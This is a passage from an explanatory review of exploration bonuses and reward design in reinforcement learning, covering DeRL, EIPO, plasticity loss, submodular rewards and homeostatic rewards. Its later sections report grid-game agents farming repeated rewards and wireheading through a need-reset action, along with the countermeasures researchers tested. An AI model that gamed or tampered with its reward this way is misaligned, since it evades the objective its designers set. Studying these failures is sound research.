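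The extra input can be large. In those image-based tests, it was a 512 × 512 matrix, or about 262,000 numbers, and needed its own network to summarise it. The finished policy also needs the counts as input, so the system has to keep tracking them after training ends. Lifelong counts also keep growing, so the network constantly receives larger numbers than any it has trained on.

### Training one policy to explore and another for the task

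*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeRL, a method that leaves the bonus unchanged but trains two separate policies. An exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. A task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward. The designer keeps the task policy at the end, so a bonus that is too large or lasts too long can't distort its objective.

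The task policy has to learn from actions that another policy chose. One way to correct for this is to weight each action by

ρ = (probability under the task policy) / (probability under the exploration policy)

Suppose the exploration policy at a junction takes an unfamiliar door 90% of the time and the door to the goal 10% of the time, while the task policy does the reverse. Each trip to the goal then gets a weight of 9 and each trip through the unfamiliar door a weight of 0.11, which restores the balance the task policy would have produced. But if the exploration policy heads for the goal only 0.1% of the time, a single such trip gets a weight of 900 and can disrupt the task policy. Schäfer and colleagues saw unstable weights that seemed to coincide with some of the sudden drops in performance. Adding a penalty for differences between the two policies made the results steadier.

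DeRL was tested on DeepSea, a grid of N × N squares. The agent starts at the top left, moves down one row per step and chooses left or right each time. It reaches the goal only if it goes right at every step. The goal gives a reward of 1 and the moves to the right subtract 0.01 in total, so the best return is 0.99. With N = 20, random choices reach the goal as rarely as in the 20-room corridor.

On the smallest grid, the researchers varied the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 100. Two of the three versions of DeRL came close to the best return at almost every weight, while ordinary agents with a single policy failed at many of the larger weights. DeRL was also more robust when the researchers varied how much each visit added to the count, over the same range. They describe this as a test of how fast the bonus declines, but for count-based bonuses it may largely repeat the test of weight.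 If a count starts at zero, adding 100 per visit instead of 1 divides a 1/√N bonus by ten at every visit.

Performance on the larger grids was less clear. The next table combines results from Schäfer and colleagues with those of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who later ran SOFE on the same task. All the agents used count-based bonuses. A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly, while DQN learns a value for each action.

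| Method | N = 10 | N = 14 | N = 20 | N = 24 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus, A2C | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary bonus, PPO | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DeRL, A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeRL, PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| DeRL, DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE, A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| SOFE, PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
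| SOFE, DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

SOFE with DQN has the highest averages on the two largest grids, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE beats DeRL on the harder versions. Their comparison leaves out agents with an ordinary bonus. At N = 20, plain A2C with a count-based bonus scored 0.74, above every version of DeRL and SOFE, while SOFE with A2C scored only 0.11. The two teams used different code and settings, so small differences mean little. Neither team reports DQN with an ordinary count-based bonus on this task, so SOFE's lead on the largest grids may be partly due to DQN. SOFE's results also vary widely, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.33 at N = 30.

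In a second environment, exploring conflicts with the task. The agent walks along a hallway to a goal and must then stay there to keep receiving reward, although unexplored squares may lie beyond it. Here, all the methods were sensitive to the weight of the bonus. On some of the harder hallways, DeRL needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents, but the version with DQN failed throughout.

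The researchers also trained an exploration policy on the bonus alone. On the smallest DeepSea grid, this policy never achieved a high return, but the task policy learned to solve the grid from the exploration policy's experience. A designer who monitors only the acting policy could therefore miss what the agent has learned. In a harder hallway, the two policies became too different, and the task policy performed worse.

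DeRL requires training a second policy, and its exploration policy still has the original problem of learning from a bonus based on counts it doesn't observe. A designer might combine DeRL with SOFE to keep both policies stable.

### Letting task reward set the weight of the bonus

Choosing the weight of the bonus by trial and error takes many runs, and the best weight may change during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight automatically with a method called EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization). It trains a mixed policy, which learns from both the task reward and the bonus, and a task policy, which learns from the task reward only. The mixed policy must maximise the sum of the two rewards while earning as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus.

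Nobody knows what that best policy would earn, so EIPO uses the current task policy as a stand-in. The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α)rᵉ + rⁱ

where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the bonus and α is a number that is never negative. From time to time, the training system updates α by

α ← α − β(Jmixed − Jtask)

where each J is an estimate of a policy's return in task reward, and β is a step size. Suppose α is 1, so the bonus counts half as much as task reward. If the mixed policy earns 6, the task policy earns 10 and β is 0.1, α rises to 1.4 and the relative weight of the bonus falls to 0.42. If the mixed policy earns 10 and the task policy 6, α falls to 0.6 and the weight rises to 0.63. The bonus therefore loses influence when it costs task reward and gains influence when it helps.

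One of the two policies collects experience while the other learns from it, and they switch roles when progress stops. This works only if they behave similarly, so the method limits how much their action probabilities can differ in each update.

The researchers first tried a small map with a goal at the top and, along a bottom corridor, objects that moved every episode. The objects kept producing a bonus, much like a noisy TV, and distracted an agent trained with random network distillation. EIPO did better than that agent and slightly better than one with no bonus, which sometimes failed to find the goal. α fell for about the first half-million training steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after a million steps.

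Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one beats another on a game, where 0.5 means no consistent difference. All the agents used PPO. Random network distillation had a probability of 0.49 of beating an agent with no bonus, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO, using the same bonus, had a probability of 0.65 of beating the agent with no bonus and 0.59 of beating an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, as it would under such a schedule, but in some it fell. In the game Carnival, the score jumped as α fell late in training.

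Most of the gain seems to come from avoiding distraction. On the games where random network distillation beats an agent with no bonus, EIPO's average normalised score was 436 and random network distillation's was 385, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. An adaptation of DeRL that forced its two policies to stay close together, but without the condition on task reward, scored only 1.5 on these games. This supports the condition but isn't evidence against the original DeRL.

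The condition doesn't account for rewards that neither policy has found. If both policies earn nothing, they satisfy it, and α provides no signal to explore more or less. EIPO also replaces one setting with two, the starting value of α and the step size β. The same values worked across all 61 games with random network distillation, but gains were less consistent with a bonus based on prediction error.

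If the agent explores poorly despite a sensible bonus, giving it the counts as input addresses the likely cause. If it explores well but still seeks novelty after training, separate policies help. EIPO suits new tasks where it isn't clear whether a bonus is needed. None of these three methods repairs a network that has lost the ability to learn.

### How a network can lose the ability to learn

In a task with rare rewards, a value network may spend millions of steps learning to predict zero. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* that this can damage the network. The network turns each situation into a list of numbers, its features φ, and multiplies them by weights w to get the value. It can learn to predict zero everywhere by shrinking the features until its last layer receives nearly the same input for every situation.

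Suppose a network has a single feature with a value of 1 and weight w, and it receives a reward of 1 where it had predicted zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update to w changes the prediction by 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. If the feature has shrunk to 0.001, one update changes the prediction by only 0.1 × 0.001², or one ten-millionth. Earlier layers could in principle restore the feature, but many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero in every situation receives no correction.

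Lyle and colleagues also give a formula for the shrinking in an idealised network, which has a very large number of outputs with fixed weights. When reward is zero, its features after training time t are

Φ(t) = e^(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0)

where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one. Take two rooms, with an equal chance of being in either at the next step, and γ = 0.99. The formula then splits the features into their average over the two rooms, which shrinks as e^(−0.01t), and the difference between the rooms, which shrinks as e^(−t). At t = 5, 95% of the average remains but less than 1% of the difference. So in this example, the network loses its ability to tell the rooms apart long before its features vanish.

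The researchers measured the damage in two ways. For target-fitting capacity, they copied a network partway through training and gave the copy a new, arbitrary function to learn. After a fixed number of training steps, they recorded its average squared error:

C = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

Here f is the new function, g is what the copy has learned, and the average is over many functions and situations x. A higher value means less capacity remains. The functions came from other networks with random weights, because testing on the agent's own targets would be misleading. While the agent receives no reward, a network that can only output zero fits those targets perfectly.

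The second measure, feature rank, takes less computation. It counts how many independent directions the features use, ignoring any they barely use. It is the number of singular values above a small threshold, such as 0.01, after the feature matrix is divided by the square root of the number of situations sampled. If three rooms have the features (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (2, 0), the rank is 1. The last layer can then only scale all three values together, so it can't raise the first room's value to 1 without giving the others 0.5 and 2.

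In a simple test, networks learned 30 arbitrary functions of the same 1,000 images, one after another. Smaller networks fitted the later functions progressively worse, while the largest, with about a million parameters, fitted them better. In most of the Atari games tested, agents became modestly worse at fitting new functions. Feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards. It collapsed most in an agent with many outputs that all had to predict zero, as one would expect from the formula.

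In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's features collapsed, and it began to learn the game only after they recovered. Among games where a standard agent scores below humans, it mostly scored less than half the human average when its feature rank was low. A high rank didn't guarantee success, since an agent can fail for many other reasons.

These experiments used tasks with rare rewards. A novelty bonus that fades before the agent finds any task reward could cause the same damage, because it also leaves the network with near-zero targets, but Lyle and colleagues didn't test that case.

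### Holding the features near their starting point

Their remedy, initial feature regularization or InFeR, gives the network a second job that never reduces to predicting zero. The designer adds k extra outputs to the network and records what they produce before training. During training, the network pays a penalty when these outputs drift:

penalty = average over x of Σ (gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²

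The sum runs over the k extra outputs gᵢ, θ is the network's current weights, θ₀ is its starting weights and β is a scaling factor. In the main experiments k was 10 and β was 100. Since the recorded outputs differ between situations, the network incurs a penalty if it shrinks all its features to zero.

The clearest gains were on Montezuma's Revenge. A version of DQN that explored only by taking random actions had never scored there. With InFeR, it overtook Rainbow, a stronger agent with a better method of exploration, during the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Adding InFeR to Rainbow also improved it greatly. Neither agent received a novelty bonus.

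Lyle and colleagues conclude that poor exploration only partly explains why agents fail on such games. An agent may find a reward and be unable to learn from it. A designer who sees no progress might respond with a larger bonus when the problem is the network. The scores don't fully separate the two causes, though, because changing an agent's network can also change where it goes, and therefore the experience it gathers.

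Across 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow's results overall but slowed learning in a few, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the network's last hidden layer reduced or removed most of those losses, which suggests that the penalty uses up capacity that a small network needs. Attaching fixed random features to the last layer had no benefit, so InFeR seems to work by changing how the earlier layers learn.

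### Which repairs work for agents trained with PPO

The agents in those experiments relearn from stored experience. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO, which learns only from experience just collected with its current policy. They use "plasticity loss" to mean a network's declining ability to fit new data. They trained agents in ten rounds on small mazes containing rewarding and punishing jewels. Between rounds they scrambled the agent's view, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old.

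When the view was scrambled or the mazes were replaced, agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with a fresh network. The new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones, so keeping the weights hurt performance even when the task got no harder.

Larger weights and more dead units, which output zero for every input, both correlated with a greater loss of performance. Earlier studies of agents that learn from stored experience had linked the loss to the size of the gradients or to how much the weights change at each update, but neither correlated significantly with it in PPO. In a statistical model that included all the measures, weight size and gradient size predicted performance on the training mazes, while only dead units predicted performance on unfamiliar ones. These correlations don't establish what causes the loss.

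The remedies that worked best pull the whole network towards its starting condition a little at every update. Regenerative regularization adds a penalty for the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Soft shrink and perturb changes every weight x after each update to

(1 − β)x + βx₀

where x₀ is a new random starting value. With β at one in a million, as in the maze experiments, a weight that training leaves alone halves in about 690,000 updates. Because these methods act all the time, the designer doesn't have to know when the data have changed. That is useful with a fading bonus, which has no clear moment of change.

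Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, preserved performance on the training mazes but not reliably on new ones. Combining it with soft shrink and perturb gave the best results overall. Replacing only the final layer with a fresh one failed under all three kinds of change. Two remedies that alter the network's design were unreliable or made things worse, although they had worked for other agents.

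Other repairs target single units. A dormant neuron is one whose average activity is far below that of its layer. Its score is

average activity of the neuron / average activity over all neurons in the layer

ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides each neuron's average activity by the average for its layer and, at regular intervals, gives neurons that score below a threshold new random weights. In a layer of four neurons with average activities of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1, so a threshold of 0.025 would reset only the fourth. Juliani and Ash found that ReDo reduced the loss of plasticity in PPO but was the weakest of the methods that helped. When new mazes were added to the old, it did worse than no repair at all.

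They also tested two of the remedies on agents that explored Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation. Across 20 runs each, agents with either soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularization earned more reward than agents without. The shrinking was very gentle, with β set to 10⁻⁸. Both the bonus and the rooms the agent sees change during this game, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the fading bonus.

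Pulling weights back towards their starting values could also erase something the agent still needs. If the agent has stopped visiting a corridor because the bonus there has run out, training no longer reinforces the route, and the pull may slowly make the agent forget it. A designer who uses these methods on a long task should therefore check that the agent can still reach places it found early on, and keep the pull weak enough that it can.

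## Paying less for repeated behaviour on purpose

A designer normally wants a novelty bonus to fade once the agent has explored. In some tasks, though, the designer wants a permanently lower reward for repetition, because a repeat is worth less than the first time even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

A designer may reduce the reward for repeated behaviour to get coverage or variety. For a drone that photographs gorilla nests, a second picture of the same clearing adds little. Another reason is to prevent farming, as with the soccer-playing agent that could collect points by touching the ball over and over. A designer may also want to stop an agent from pursuing one quantity without limit. A heating system that earns a point for every extra degree has an incentive to heat the house forever, which the designer can avoid by giving points only for getting closer to 21 degrees.

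*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that chooses its own goals. Because nobody gives it a task, it never gets a signal that it has finished, and it could keep cleaning a table that is already clean. The researchers therefore give it less credit for each further similar action. The scoring compares the actions' names, objects and effects, so the agent loses no credit for cleaning a second table.

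### Boredom as a means and as a goal

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes two roles of boredom. Boredom can make an agent explore and so find better options, but an agent that explores only for this purpose has no more use for boredom once it knows the best option. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would spend some of its resources looking for better methods, and less as the improvements got smaller, while always making paperclips by the best method it knew. Yudkowsky thinks people value a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake, even if that taste first evolved because it made them explore.

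Suppose an agent in the garden with two bushes knows that the near bush gives 4 berries per visit and the far bush gives 3. If its goal is to collect as many berries as possible, it will never go to the far bush again. But suppose the designer instead scores each bush by the square root of the total berries it has yielded, and adds the two scores. Over 70 visits, staying at the near bush scores √280, or 16.7. The best plan, 40 visits to the near bush and 30 to the far one, scores √160 + √90, or 22.1. An agent that maximizes this score therefore keeps visiting both bushes, even though it has nothing left to learn about either.

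The paperclip example assumes that the best option stays the best. If payoffs change over time, checking the alternatives can remain worthwhile indefinitely, so an agent with no taste for variety may still vary its behaviour. Some readers of the essay objected that many people happily play the same game thousands of times. This objection is about what people value and doesn't affect the difference between the two agents in the garden.

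The designer also has to define what counts as a repeat. Yudkowsky points out that a video game level doesn't become new because its pixels change shade, and that nobody would want to get bored with breathing. An agent that earns the full reward for each recoloured level can keep collecting it by playing the same level in different colours. But if the agent loses reward for each repeated footstep, it may stop walking to places it needs to reach.

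### Rewards where each further visit adds less

The reward for coverage depends on what the agent has already visited. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, describe such rewards with a function F that gives a value to the whole set of states an agent has visited. F is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every state v outside B,

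F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

In words, visiting v adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one.

For example, a drone flies over a row of nine squares. Each photo covers the square below the drone and one square on either side, and F is the number of squares covered so far. After a photo from square 2, a photo from square 5 adds three squares. After photos from squares 2 and 3, the same photo adds only two, because square 4 is already covered. Photos from squares 2, 3 and 5 cover six squares, while photos from squares 2, 5 and 8 cover all nine.

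A reward can also stop abruptly at a quota. If the designer wants dᵢ items from group i, F can be the sum over groups of

min(items collected from group i, dᵢ)

An agent that needs two apples and one pear then gets nothing for a third apple.

SOFE handles such a reward by showing the agent what it has already covered. Prajapat and colleagues instead keep the agent's input small and change how it gets credit for its actions.

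Their agent observes its current state and the time step. They proved that such an agent can do as well as one that remembers everything if the environment has no randomness and a fixed starting point. In the hallway with ten rooms, it could enter room 1 on the first trip, room 2 on the second, and so on, without recording where it had been. The agent in the earlier example couldn't do this because it didn't observe the time step. When moves have random results, memory can help again, because the agent can no longer tell from the time step which rooms it has entered.

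Finding the best route is hard even for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Prajapat and colleagues proved that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible value on every problem. The share it can guarantee shrinks roughly as 1/log(OPT), where OPT is the best possible value. Their proof shows that the problem includes a known hard one, in which a traveller with limited time must choose a route through the most valuable set of stops.

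The theorem concerns the worst case, and much of the difficulty comes from having to travel between states. If the agent can get from any state to any other in one move that almost always succeeds, the paper's method, with a suitable form of policy, converges to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

The method, SubPO (submodular policy optimization), rewards each state for its marginal gain, which is what that state adds to the value of the route so far:

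F(s | τ) = F(τ ∪ {s}) − F(τ)

Here τ is the set of states the agent has visited. SubPO is a policy gradient method, and it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

average of Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) [ Σ F(sⱼ₊₁ | τⱼ) − b ], with the inner sum over all j ≥ i

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the action at step i, τⱼ is the route up to step j, and b is a baseline that reduces random variation. Each action gets credit only for the gains that come after it.

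On the route through squares 2, 3 and 5, the three photos add 3, 1 and 2 squares. Moving from square 2 to square 3 therefore gets a credit of 1 + 2 = 3 before subtracting the baseline. On the better route, moving from square 2 to square 5 gets 3 + 3 = 6, so training favours it. Neither move gets credit for the photo from square 2, which the drone had already taken.

Prajapat and colleagues applied SubPO to tasks such as monitoring wildlife, exploring buildings and controlling simulated robots, and report that it found effective strategies. But the agent still improves its policy in small steps, so it can settle on a mediocre route.

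Their rewards also never lower the total when the agent does more. A third apple adds nothing. A designer who wants to discourage excess needs a reward that can become negative.

### Paying for the fall in a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed such a reward to explain how animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose close to a set point. They define a drive D, which grows with the distance from the set point. The reward for an action is the fall in the drive:

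r = D(before) − D(after)

Take a single need h with a set point of 0, and let the drive be D = h². If h starts at 0.5, the drive is 0.25. Reducing the need to 0.4 lowers the drive to 0.16 and gives a reward of 0.09. Four more steps of 0.1 give rewards of 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. A sixth step would take h past the set point to −0.1 and give a reward of −0.01, so eating too much, for example, gives the agent a negative reward.

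The total has an upper limit because the intermediate drives cancel. Over T steps,

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ, with t = T

Since the drive can't fall below zero, the total reward is at most D₀, which is 0.25 in the example. The agent can't increase the total by letting the need grow back, because it loses as much reward while the need rises as it gains by relieving it again. A similar cancellation limited the total reward for learning progress.

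Cancellation also means that, without discounting, the agent has no reason to relieve its need quickly. Suppose one agent relieves its need of 0.5 at the first step. Another lets the need rise to 1 at the first step, for a reward of −0.75, and relieves it completely at the tenth, for a reward of 1. Both total 0.25. Similarly, an animal could let its temperature drift dangerously and lose no reward if it recovered by the end. With γ = 0.9, the first agent's return is still 0.25, but the second agent's is −0.75 + 0.9⁹, or about −0.36. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the policy that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of the drives.

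Some people who work on AI safety regard such limits as a protection. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025) argues this for AI agents in general, and *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposes a set of test environments for agents with several bounded objectives. On this view, a need has a best level, so an agent that has reached it gains nothing from extreme actions. An agent with several needs should also attend to whichever one it has neglected. If D is the sum of the squared needs, reducing a need by 0.1 gives a reward of 0.19 when that need stands at 1, but only 0.01 when it stands at 0.1.

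### A test of satiation rewards

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a limit on the total protects such a reward from exploitation. The experiments used two small grid games. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The task reward is close to 1 for a quick solution and 0 for failure.

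The agent also has three needs, each starting at 0.5 in every episode. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object (a key, in KeyCorridor) removes the need to grasp, and opening a door removes the need to open. All three needs grow by a fixed amount g at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The satiation reward is the fall in the sum of the squared needs, so its total can't exceed 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The agent's input includes its needs, so a lack of information about them can't explain its mistakes.

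For most settings, Metoyer trained 20 agents with PPO, each with a different random seed, for 2 million steps per agent. Metoyer counted the task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. Before each of the last three rounds of experiments, Metoyer wrote the predictions and scoring rules into a file and recorded its hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. No outside service recorded the times, so readers can't confirm that the files came before the results. But the paper reports all 23 hypotheses, including the 9 that the data didn't support.

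In DoorKey, all 20 agents with a satiation reward and g = 1/160 solved the task, compared with 11 of 20 that received only the task reward. Faster growth in the needs didn't consistently help or hurt learning speed, although Metoyer had expected growing needs to speed up learning by penalising wasted time. The median number of steps before agents first solved the task was 283,424 with g = 0, where each need gives reward only until the agent has relieved it, 221,640 with g = 1/640, the fastest setting, and 311,832 with g = 1/160. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent for the subgoals of finding the key and opening the door.

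Metoyer then removed those rewards by keeping only the need to explore. At g = 1/640, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey, and at g = 1/160, none did. With an episodic novelty bonus of 0.001/√N, where N counts how often the agent has seen a view in the current episode, 17 of 20 solved it. The faster growth rate also came with a much larger weight on the satiation reward, because Metoyer set the weights so that an agent acting at random would earn the same average bonus in each case. At that weight, the satiation reward could total about 1.8, more than the task reward, which may have contributed to the failures.

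### Farming a reward that doesn't pay

A growing need lets the agent farm rewards. In DoorKey, it can drop the key and pick it up again each time its need to grasp has grown. Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it hadn't solved the task and was still repeating rewarded events more than five times per episode at the end of training. None of the 20 agents farmed at g = 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

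When the need to grasp grows faster, each repeat looks more valuable. If the agent picks something up every ten steps to relieve that need, each pick-up gives a reward of 0.0625 at a growth rate of g = 1/40, but only 0.004 at g = 1/160. In both cases, the agent lost as much while the need was growing as it gains from the pick-up. An agent that fails to connect those losses with the gain may mistake the cycle for a net gain.

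This can't be the whole explanation, because Metoyer tried to predict farming with a formula based on growth, discounting and reward size, and the formula failed. It predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most two farmers out of ten, but there were still seven. Farming also didn't seem to result from failing to find the goal early enough, because 10 of 20 agents still became farmers when they began their early training in the same room as the goal.

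In recordings of agents trained at g = 1/20, the farmers' total satiation reward was negative, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. They kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs stayed close to 1. For example, an episode that ends with needs of 0.2, 1 and 1 has a total of 0.75 − 2.04, or −1.29. Opening the door would have given an immediate reward of about 1, far more than another pick-up. So giving the agents several needs, with rewards that rise for neglected ones, didn't ensure that they would attend to all of them.

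In KeyCorridor, by contrast, farming was at most a temporary phase. Agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, with a median peak of 28 pick-ups per episode at the fastest growth rate, but almost all stopped, and every agent solved the task.

Farming in DoorKey also depended on whether training used normalisation. PPO compares how well each action turned out with what the agent expected, and designers often normalise these differences by rescaling them to a standard spread within each small batch. At g = 1/40, 27 of 60 agents farmed with normalisation and none of 60 did without it. But normalisation also helped agents learn from rare rewards. With only the task reward, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey with normalisation and none did without it, so Metoyer doesn't recommend switching it off.

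Rewarding each event only once per episode is a simpler way to prevent farming. When Metoyer tried this, all 20 agents solved DoorKey and none farmed. An earlier version of the same control had led agents to prolong their episodes, so a designer should check episode length as well as how often the agent repeats an event.

### When the agent can reset its own needs

Wireheading means tampering with the reward signal itself, whereas farming works through events in the game. To test wireheading, Metoyer made an action that normally does nothing set all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.75.

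| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 agents solved DoorKey without the reset action and 2 of 80 with it. With normalisation, a resettable satiation reward was also worse than none, since 11 of 20 agents had solved DoorKey with the task reward alone.

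In DoorKey, the agents' policies stayed close to random, with entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, where 1.95 means choosing all seven actions equally often. The agents had not learned to press reset all the time. They used it on 6% or 10% of steps at g = 1/160 and on 27% or 19% at g = 1/40, compared with the 14% expected from random choices. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task.

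The agent could have earned more by solving the task. An episode without a solution can earn at most 0.75, with or without resets. If the agent instead presses reset once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, with g = 1/160 and γ = 0.99, it gets 0.75 for the reset and about 0.82 for the solution, and loses about 0.03 as its needs grow. Its return is then about 1.54, about twice the most it can earn without a solution.

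Metoyer checked this by finding the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per game and adding one or two resets. The best such plan for each layout earned at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72 on the same DoorKey layouts. The check came after the experiments and assumes an agent that can see the whole map, but the trained agents saw only part of it. However, other agents with the same limited view solved both games when they had no reset action, so the limited view alone doesn't explain the failure.

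The check also showed that growing needs can undermine the task. At g = 1/20 in DoorKey, without a reset action, the needs rose so fast that the shortest solution earned at most 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. Solving was still best on all of them, but only if the agent relieved its grasping need a second time along the way. A designer should therefore calculate the return from a good solution before training, because limiting the satiation reward doesn't guarantee that solving the task yields a higher return.

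In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with a reset action reached the goal at least once, with a median first success after about 27,000 steps. Few partly learned the task and then became less successful, so most seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning from it.

Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses reset about once every seven steps. At g = 1/160, each need grows to only about 0.04 in that time, so random behaviour already earns nearly the full satiation reward. The agent has little to gain by changing how it acts, except through the rare task reward. Normalisation may make that reward even harder to learn from, because frequent resets affect how it is scaled for PPO. We can't tell from the runs without normalisation, because those agents failed to learn from the task reward even when they had no reset action.

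### Charging for a reset

Charging the agent for each reset brought back the task. The next table gives results for DoorKey with g = 1/160 and normalisation.

| Cost per reset | Agents that solved the task | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer calculated that, on a smaller grid that requires no exploration, the best policy stops using the reset action when its penalty exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy still uses reset once and then solves the task, but most of the trained agents kept using it and failed. At 0.1, some agents still used reset, but all of them solved the task, whereas Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would.

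The total penalty for acting at random may explain the difference. A random agent presses reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, it loses 0.91, a little more than the largest possible satiation reward. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses 9.1, so it has a strong reason to move away from random behaviour. A designer might therefore set the penalty by how much a poorly trained agent would lose over an episode, since a penalty just large enough to change the best policy may not be enough. Even with the 0.1 penalty, agents learned more slowly than those without a reset action.

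These results partly support the case for bounded objectives. In runs without normalisation, Metoyer also tried a bonus that gave a fixed reward for every event, with no limit. All 20 agents farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode, whereas no agent with a satiation reward farmed under the same training method. Because agents could get at most 0.75 from failing, they had no incentive to give up the task for resets. The limit therefore reduced the incentive for extreme actions, which is what Pihlakas and Pyykkö are concerned with, but it didn't ensure that a standard learning method would find the policy that the reward favoured.

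How far this applies beyond the two games is unknown. This is a preprint by a single author who tested only one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. Those settings included a small entropy term, which could have strongly affected agents that ended up acting almost at random. The program also failed to detect doors opening during the first training episode in each copy of the game, and the effect is unclear.

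The reset action was also always available and, in most runs, carried no penalty. In other settings, an agent might have to learn a long series of steps before it could tamper with its reward, so it might learn the task first. A designer can penalize tampering only after working out how the agent could do it and how to detect it. That was easy here because the agent could tamper only through a single known action.

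## Discouraging repeated answers when training language models

A language model chooses among more than 100,000 actions at every step, whereas the agents in Metoyer's grid games chose among seven. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to the text so far, and the model's policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning makes these models better at solving problems, but it also tends to make them repeat the same few answers. Several research teams have tried to prevent this by reducing the reward for answers the model has already given.

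### Scoring each answer against the rest of its group

A computer program can check the final answer to many maths and coding problems. During training, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the reward typically arrives only at the end, so the model gets no separate reward for good steps along the way.

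A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training system gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When k of n answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(k/(n − k)). The table gives these advantages for groups of eight answers.

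| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

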